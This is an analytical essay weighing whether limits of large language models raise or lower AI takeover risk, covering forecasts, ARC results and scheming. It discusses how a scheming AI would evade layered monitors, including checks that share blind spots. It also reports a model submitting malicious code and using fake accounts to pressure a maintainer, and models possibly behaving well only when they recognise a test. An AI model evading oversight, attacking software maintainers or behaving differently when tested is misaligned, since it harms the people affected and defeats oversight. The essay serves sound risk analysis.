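A made-up example shows how much the sceptics' premise could change the risk. It assumes that, over some fixed period, LLMs have a 50% chance of leading to transformative AI, all other designs together have a 30% chance, and the two routes are independent. The chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%, so the chance of transformative AI is 65%. If such AI has a 20% chance of causing disaster, the risk is 13%.

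If a sceptic persuades us to cut the LLM route's probability of success to 5%, the chance that both routes fail rises to 0.95 × 0.7, or 66.5%, and the risk falls by about half. But the risk returns to about its original level if the unfamiliar route doubles the chance of disaster.

| Assumptions | Transformative AI | Disaster, given such AI | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs 50%, other designs 30% | 65% | 20% | 13% |
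| LLMs 5%, other designs 30% | 33.5% | 20% | 6.7% |
| LLMs 5%, other designs 30%, more dangerous | 33.5% | 40% | 13.4% |

The last row slightly overstates the case for Byrnes's side. Anyone who thinks other designs carry a 40% chance of disaster should have thought so before hearing the sceptic, which puts the starting risk above 13%. Suppose LLMs get there first whenever both routes would work, and the first system to arrive determines the outcome. The starting risk is then 0.5 × 20% plus 0.5 × 0.3 × 40%, or 16%. Cutting the LLM route's chance of working to 5% lowers the risk to 12.4%, so the sceptic's argument is still good news, but much less so.

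Doubts about LLMs can lower the risk for the next decade and still raise it over the long run. If other designs are certain to succeed eventually, the starting risk is 0.5 × 20% plus 0.5 × 40%, or 30%. Cutting the LLM route's chance of success to 5% raises the risk to 39%, because the more dangerous design then almost always arrives first. Similarly, Byrnes wrote in a 2023 post that he would worry slightly less if he thought LLMs could become transformative AI.

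The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. If LLMs fall short because intelligence is harder to build than expected, other designs are probably less likely to succeed too. If Alexander is right that companies would move their money, other designs become more likely to succeed when LLMs stall. Raising their probability from 30% to 50% in the second row of the table brings the risk back up to 10.5%. LLMs might also speed up research on other designs. In one outcome described in *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a post on AI progress, LLMs never become general AI but can still automate research on systems like themselves, and some of that skill could carry over to other designs.

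### Would a new design be more dangerous?

The 40% is invented, so the example can't show that a new design would be worse. Byrnes has two reasons to think it would be. When Shapira pressed him for an overall chance of doom, he said 90%.

His first reason is that the new design might improve very suddenly. In *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, Byrnes proposes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain has and LLMs lack. An LLM learns by imitating human text. This makes it useful early, but he thinks it also makes it hard for the LLM to go far beyond what people already know. A system that learned more as a brain does would have to work everything out from scratch, and might look worthless for years. By the time it did anything impressive, most of the hard work would be done. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself.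 Once such a program reaches the level of a skilled human, which takes a lot of work, it needs little more to go far past that level.

Byrnes guesses that going from "seemingly irrelevant" AI to superintelligence (AI that works things out far better and faster than people in nearly every field) would take at most about two years and between zero and 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast built around LLMs, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes also thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a system as capable as a person. If he is right, developers could reach superintelligence before releasing a product, so nobody would have years of small failures to learn from, and governments monitoring giant data centres might see nothing unusual.

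Byrnes bases these numbers on his reading of neuroscience and presents them as guesses. He estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety instead think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom make a sudden leap that somebody could have made years earlier. His counterexamples include wheeled suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Only the last resembles the leap he has in mind, and the baseball bat is a weak comparison because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve it. Alexander's view also counts against a jump, since he expects progress under a new design to continue at the old rate from wherever LLMs stop. Both agree that a new design wouldn't remove the risk, but only Byrnes gives a reason to move from the second row of the table to the third.

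Byrnes also cited the Riemann hypothesis, then still unproven despite a million-dollar prize, as evidence that a problem can stay unsolved for a long time without needing an enormously complicated solution. The example now counts against another of his claims, that LLMs would help researchers find the next AI design only in the way that ordinary software tools do. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Supplying a crucial step in a proof people had sought since 1859 goes well beyond what ordinary software tools do, though inventing a new kind of AI may demand other skills.

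His second reason, which Ruthenis gave in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), is that LLMs can teach researchers almost nothing about aligning AGI. He argued that LLMs seem safe because nothing inside them secretly works out how its actions will affect the world and picks the ones that serve its own goals. But people use the same kind of planning to invent things and carry out long projects, so developers who give AI this ability will remove a limit on both what it can do and how dangerous it can be. Ruthenis imagines an engineer who correctly concludes that LLMs are safe, then finds a small change that fixes one of their weaknesses. The engineer still thinks of the result as an LLM and doesn't notice that the change has removed the reason for thinking it safe.

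Byrnes similarly distinguishes LLMs from future AI. When Shapira said the obedience of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had made him slightly less worried, Byrnes replied that Claude's niceness is no evidence either way about more powerful future AI. He thinks LLMs behave fairly well because they get most of their abilities from imitating people. He argues that a system that learns by keeping whatever gets results won't pick up decency this way, and will be ruthless unless someone works out how to make it kind. Human brains also learn from results, and most people aren't ruthless, so Byrnes believes a solution exists and studies the brain to find it.

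If this is right, someone who thinks LLMs are a dead end can't treat well-behaved LLMs as a reason to worry less about their successors. An LLM that deceives its users would also be poor evidence that its successor will do the same. The case for a more dangerous successor then depends on theory and on older programs such as AlphaZero, which optimized only for a score.

Ruthenis's title is also stronger than his argument supports. A commenter replied that researchers can learn a lot from present systems by deliberately building misaligned ones and studying them. The same commenter gave around a 15% chance that AI will be able to automate research while still doing all its serious planning in written steps that people could read. Such a system would be very capable but would have great difficulty hiding a plot. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate, but stood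 by his main point that general AI need not share the limits of today's models.

### What delay is worth

If the limits of LLMs delay transformative AI, people will have longer to prepare. Byrnes thinks a delay would be better because he thinks safety researchers are making slow but steady progress. The extra years will help less if nobody knows what to prepare for. Engineers can't test safeguards for a machine that nobody has designed, and if Ruthenis is right, much of their work on LLMs in the meantime won't carry over to it.

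Byrnes responds by studying the brain now, because he expects the next design to resemble it. That makes sense if his guess is right. In 2023 he wrote that he seemed to be the only full-time researcher on existential risk who thought the most likely route lay entirely outside deep learning. He added that much of his safety work would also apply to some deep-learning systems.

Delay is also harder to arrange if the danger lies outside LLMs. Byrnes thought that a pause on giant training runs would probably help if LLMs were the route to transformative AI, but would probably backfire if they weren't, because researchers who couldn't scale up would put more effort into finding better algorithms. In 2025 he added that campaigns against LLMs can help the people trying to replace them, who can say they don't like LLMs either and present their own work as the safe alternative. LeCun has long described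 his approach as more controllable than LLMs. In October 2026, with his new company under way, he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

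## How much ability to handle new situations would an AI need to take over?

A new design matters less if LLMs can already handle enough novelty to seize control. In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a June 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher who writes as eggsyntax suggested a minimum level of ability. The post argues that an AI system could hardly carry out a coup if it couldn't schedule a meeting with the copies of itself that were involved.

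General reasoning, as eggsyntax used the term, means thinking carefully, step by step, including in new situations. The ability to handle new situations is close to fluid intelligence. If LLMs lack it, and neither scaling nor scaffolding makes up for that, then dangerous AI is at least one breakthrough away.

### Blocks, meetings and forecasts

The evidence that LLMs lacked general reasoning came mostly from puzzles. In Blocksworld, the solver has to find a series of moves that turns one arrangement of coloured blocks into another. The best LLM of the time solved 57.6% of these problems but almost none once researchers disguised them by renaming the objects and moves. That looked like memorization, because someone who understands the rules should be able to cope with new names. But eggsyntax noted that the new names themselves made the problems harder. In one version, an object could "feast"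 another object, and in a second version, the names were random strings of letters and digits that a person could hardly have followed either.

The evidence from planning tasks was worse. A reader found a meeting problem in a benchmark of trips and meetings that seemed to have no solution. The official answer relied on a ten-minute journey between two districts of San Francisco, though the problem gave no travel time between them, and it left out someone the solver was supposed to meet. One trip problem required five days in Bucharest, four in London and seven in Reykjavik, all within 14 days. These add up to 16, so the plan works only if each of the two travel days counts towards two cities. The argument that models unable to arrange a meeting could not plot a takeover had rested partly on this benchmark, and Eggsyntax added a warning to the post.

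The remaining evidence was the low scores on ARC, where GPT-4o got 9% of the public puzzles.

Eggsyntax also gave probabilities for what would happen next, which few people in this dispute have done, and revised them in November 2024 in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*. By then OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Earlier models had solved at most 4.3% of the disguised ones.

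| Forecast | June 2024 | November 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs keep improving at blocks and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% | Happened by November 2024 |
| An LLM alone reaches 85% on ARC before a hybrid system does | 10% | 20% | o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024 |
| GPT-5's generation reaches 85%, given Python and repeated attempts | 60% | 75% | o3 passed 85% before GPT-5 came out |
| GPT-6's generation does so | 75% | 90% | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5% |
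| LLMs with scaffolding do original AI research | 65% | 80% | Agents complete many short research tasks |

The least likely forecast came true about a month after the revision, if a reasoning model counts as an LLM on its own. According to the programmer Simon Willison, o3 solved 82.8% of the public puzzles even in the cheaper of its two modes. ARC Prize reported that a team from MIT and Cornell had recently reached 47.5% with test-time training. The forecast about AI research matters most for risk and is the hardest to score. Eggsyntax admitted that this forecast had no precise test and declined to bet on it either way at 65%.

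In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, a later page that collects the series, eggsyntax concludes that no fundamental limit of the design will stop LLMs from reaching AGI, which means doing the large majority of cognitive tasks as well as a large majority of people. Eggsyntax was 80% confident that LLMs would reach AGI and 85% confident that they would contribute meaningfully to AI research. Both estimates assumed that progress continued as expected, without a shortage of data or computing power.

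The scores justify much of this big change of mind. But the meeting argument treated the ability to schedule a meeting only as necessary for running a coup. If a model can schedule a meeting, that removes one reason to think it couldn't run a coup, but doesn't show that it could. A coup also isn't typical of the tasks that most people can do.

Reliability is a separate obstacle. The June post mentions an argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that LLMs fail at long tasks because small error rates compound. If each step has a 5% chance of failing, a 15-step task succeeds 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). At 1% per step, it succeeds 86% of the time. In ordinary work, an agent can notice a mistake and try again, but an AI attempting a takeover can't undo a mistake that has alerted people. If a plan has 200 steps, each with a 1% chance of exposure, it has a 13% chance of staying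 secret. Scaling may well lower the error rate, but a takeover would require a much lower one than most jobs do.

### Who solved the puzzles?

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, used GPT-4o to get a much higher ARC score than people expected from an LLM. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes the method. For each puzzle, GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 short Python programs, each a guess at the rule. Greenblatt's software ran them on the example pairs, picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o their errors and collected about 3,000 attempted repairs. It then submitted the three most common answers among the programs that reproduced every example.

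Greenblatt's method solved 50% of the public test puzzles, up from 37% before the repairs. He called this "SoTA" (state of the art) in the title, but he had compared his score with a record of 34% on a different, private set of puzzles. The system that held the record had done about as well as his on the public ones, and he said he wouldn't have claimed a record if he had known. ARC Prize later credited him with 43%, using 2,048 programs per puzzle.

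A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the intelligence had come from Greenblatt, not GPT-4o. Greenblatt had noticed that the model could barely make out the grids, turned them into text, written worked examples and designed the search, which took him six days. Eggsyntax replied that, if so, a weaker model should do just as well with the same software. Greenblatt said that GPT-2 or GPT-3 would score almost nothing, because they can hardly write code. So the model was doing something essential, but the critic could accept that and still say a person had worked out how to approach the problem.

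Chollet saw the result as a success for program search guided by a neural network, a combination he had long recommended. Greenblatt thought that if adding Python was enough to make a system a hybrid, the distinction was uninteresting, since human engineers also write better software when they can run it.

They also disagreed about learning. Chollet had said that LLMs learn nothing while they run. Greenblatt answered that one of three claims had to be false:

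1. Scoring 50% on ARC takes at least a little learning on each puzzle.
2. Picking the best of a few thousand programs isn't learning.
3. LLMs never learn from the material in a prompt.

Greenblatt rejected the third, because a few thousand random programs would almost never include a correct one, so GPT-4o must have worked out something from the examples. The critic objected that the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while it runs. Greenblatt replied that the model's internal activity changes, and that people also learn things they remember for less than a minute, which nobody denies is learning. He seems right, though the need for thousands of tries suggests that GPT-4o learned very little from each puzzle.

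The more important limit for takeover is that the method, like the search for proofs, needs a way to check its answers. Greenblatt's software could discard thousands of bad programs without consequence because each puzzle came with solved examples. An AI trying to seize power would have no solved examples of a takeover, and people would notice many of its failed attempts. It could check parts of a plan, such as whether some code runs, but not how people would respond.

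Eggsyntax also accused Chollet of treating ARC scores inconsistently. Chollet had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he doubted an LLM would reach 80% on ARC within a year, and that if one did, people would have to look at how it got there. Eggsyntax argued that low scores count against LLMs only if ARC measures reasoning about new problems, and in that case a high score has to count in their favour.

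Passing a test of fluid intelligence must count as some evidence that a model has it, but a pass can be weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose a model is equally likely to have or lack real fluid intelligence. A model that has it would pass 95% of the time, and one without it would pass 40% of the time through practice on similar puzzles. A failure then lowers the probability of fluid intelligence from 50% to about 8%, while a pass raises it only to 70%. Chollet took a similar position after o3's result. In a January 2025 remark that Willison quoted, he said that failing ARC shows an almost total inability to adapt, whereas passing shows some fluid intelligence but not how much. This difference in the strength of the evidence largely answers the charge. But because a pass is still evidence, anyone who had cited low ARC scores as a reason not to worry should have become somewhat more worried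 in December 2024.

Greenblatt thought ARC was a poor guide to dangerous abilities anyway and preferred tests of whether AI can do the work of research scientists and engineers. He was worried about policy, because Mike Knoop, who runs the ARC Prize with Chollet, had opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, on the grounds that LLMs wouldn't scale. Greenblatt pointed out that this is a good reason only if the prediction is correct. He added that the bill required only companies spending at least $100 million on a training run to test for dangerous abilities, which costs little by comparison, and to take precautions if they found any.

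### Does weak fluid intelligence make deception harder?

A 2026 LessWrong post argues that LLMs rely mostly on crystallized intelligence, and that this is great news for safety while it lasts. But it also says that LLMs have some fluid intelligence, and that there is no sharp line between the two kinds. It gives only about a 20% chance that weak fluid intelligence will seriously slow AI progress.

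The argument is about scheming, in which an AI pursues aims of its own and hides them from the people in charge. Developers can test a model's abilities, inspect its internal workings for signs of deception, use specialized AIs to watch it, and secure the computers it runs on. A scheming AI would have to get past all these safeguards at once and keep doing so as circumstances changed. The author suspects this takes very good general reasoning.

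Several safeguards could help far more than one if they fail independently. If three independent checks each catch a deception half the time, one deception in eight gets past all three. An AI that has to deceive them ten times then has about a one in a billion chance of success. But the checks may not be independent. An AI that monitors another AI of similar design, for example, may well share its blind spots. If any deception that gets past one check also gets past the other two, the chance of success is one in two each time and about one in a thousand for all ten.

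The argument also assumes that deception mostly requires fluid intelligence. Some deception surely does, but people have written about lies and conspiracies for thousands of years, and an LLM has been trained on much of that writing. Its training data can't include how its own overseers will react next week, however. The argument is therefore more convincing for long campaigns of deception against alert people than for a single lie.

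A reader of the post argued that weak fluid intelligence is a much greater handicap for a system that can't remember how it solved a new problem, because it has to solve the problem again each time. If developers give models a lasting memory of what they learn at work, a model needs to reach a rare insight only once. The reader thought this would improve efficiency more than it raised the limit on what models can do. Even so, lasting memory could weaken the protection without any change to the model's reasoning.

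The author expects the protection to end in any case when someone finds a design that learns from less data.

### When limited generality is enough

Other forum writers think this standard is too high, because people rarely solve truly new problems either. One commenter guesses that a person comes up with a really new concept perhaps a few times in a lifetime and otherwise applies methods learned from others. An AI that had learned those methods could do nearly everything and ask a human for help with the rest. If it did 99% of the work of AI research instantly and people did the remaining 1%, research would go 100 times as fast.

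But the same commenter says that AI would need to be able to solve totally new problems to outmatch people in every way and threaten their existence. On this view, an AI with limited generality could build the system that could take over.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that a collection of systems that together automated scientific and technological progress would count as transformative AI, even if none of them was a general intelligence. The critic of Greenblatt's result doubts that this would be easier to achieve than AGI. Research involves forming new ideas and sometimes abandoning old ones, so automating it may require AGI.

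The crystallized-intelligence post takes a position between these two. AI might make programmers far more productive while research was still limited by slow, expensive experiments and the need for experts with the judgement to choose them. Progress might then speed up tenfold, but over years of hard work, which is much slower than the takeoff in *AI 2027*. The post still predicts that this progress will produce a design with superhuman fluid intelligence, probably soon.

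AI might need even less fluid intelligence if people gave it control. Before the Munk Debate, Tegmark described a route in which organizations that let machines make decisions outcompete those that don't. The machines would only need to be cheaper and good enough at routine decisions, and wouldn't have to outwit anyone. If they handled new situations poorly, that would also give some protection here, because a crisis would expose the weakness and give people a reason to take back control. Whether people could take it back would depend on how many of them still knew how to do the work.

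### Research agents and a real attack

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has figures that help test whether limited generality is enough. In October 2026, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but had a 75% failure rate on the code that runs finished models.

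The commenter's arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the speedup. If these tasks made up all of AI research, and agents finished their 46% instantly with no need for checking, research would go 1/(1 − 0.46), or about 1.9 times, as fast, which is far short of 100 times. The true figure could be higher, because agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone, or lower, because people still have to check the results and do the longer tasks. In this formula, halving the share left to people doubles the speed, so going from 98% to 99% automation doubles it, as does going from zero to 50%. If the hard remainder is the part that needs fluid intelligence, the sceptics' point matters most when automation seems nearly complete.

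The uneven success rates are consistent with agents relying on crystallized intelligence, since watching a training run is more repetitive than writing specialized code. But the rates could also be uneven because the code is harder, so they don't show which kind of intelligence the agents lack. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was nevertheless worried enough in September to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

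OpenAI's figures measure useful work and contain no evidence of harm. An incident during a test in July 2026 is more informative about harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

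When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. This is a problem for Mitchell's argument about common sense, because the model attacked even though it could often identify the harm.

The attack may not have required much fluid intelligence. Human attackers had already combined malicious code with pressure on a maintainer in the XZ Utils case, discovered in 2024, so the model could have learned the idea from text. This supports Marcus's view that a system's access can matter more than its intelligence. It also makes the crystallized-intelligence argument less reassuring, because a model can hurt someone without keeping up a deception for months.

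Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their responses also described the situation as a test more often. They may behave better in general, or only in situations they classify as tests.

To take over, an AI would have to do far more than either OpenAI's agents or Mythos 5 did. Researchers chose the agents' tasks and cooperated with them. Mythos 5 acted against someone's interests, but it didn't gain lasting control of anything or hold out against people who were trying to shut it down.
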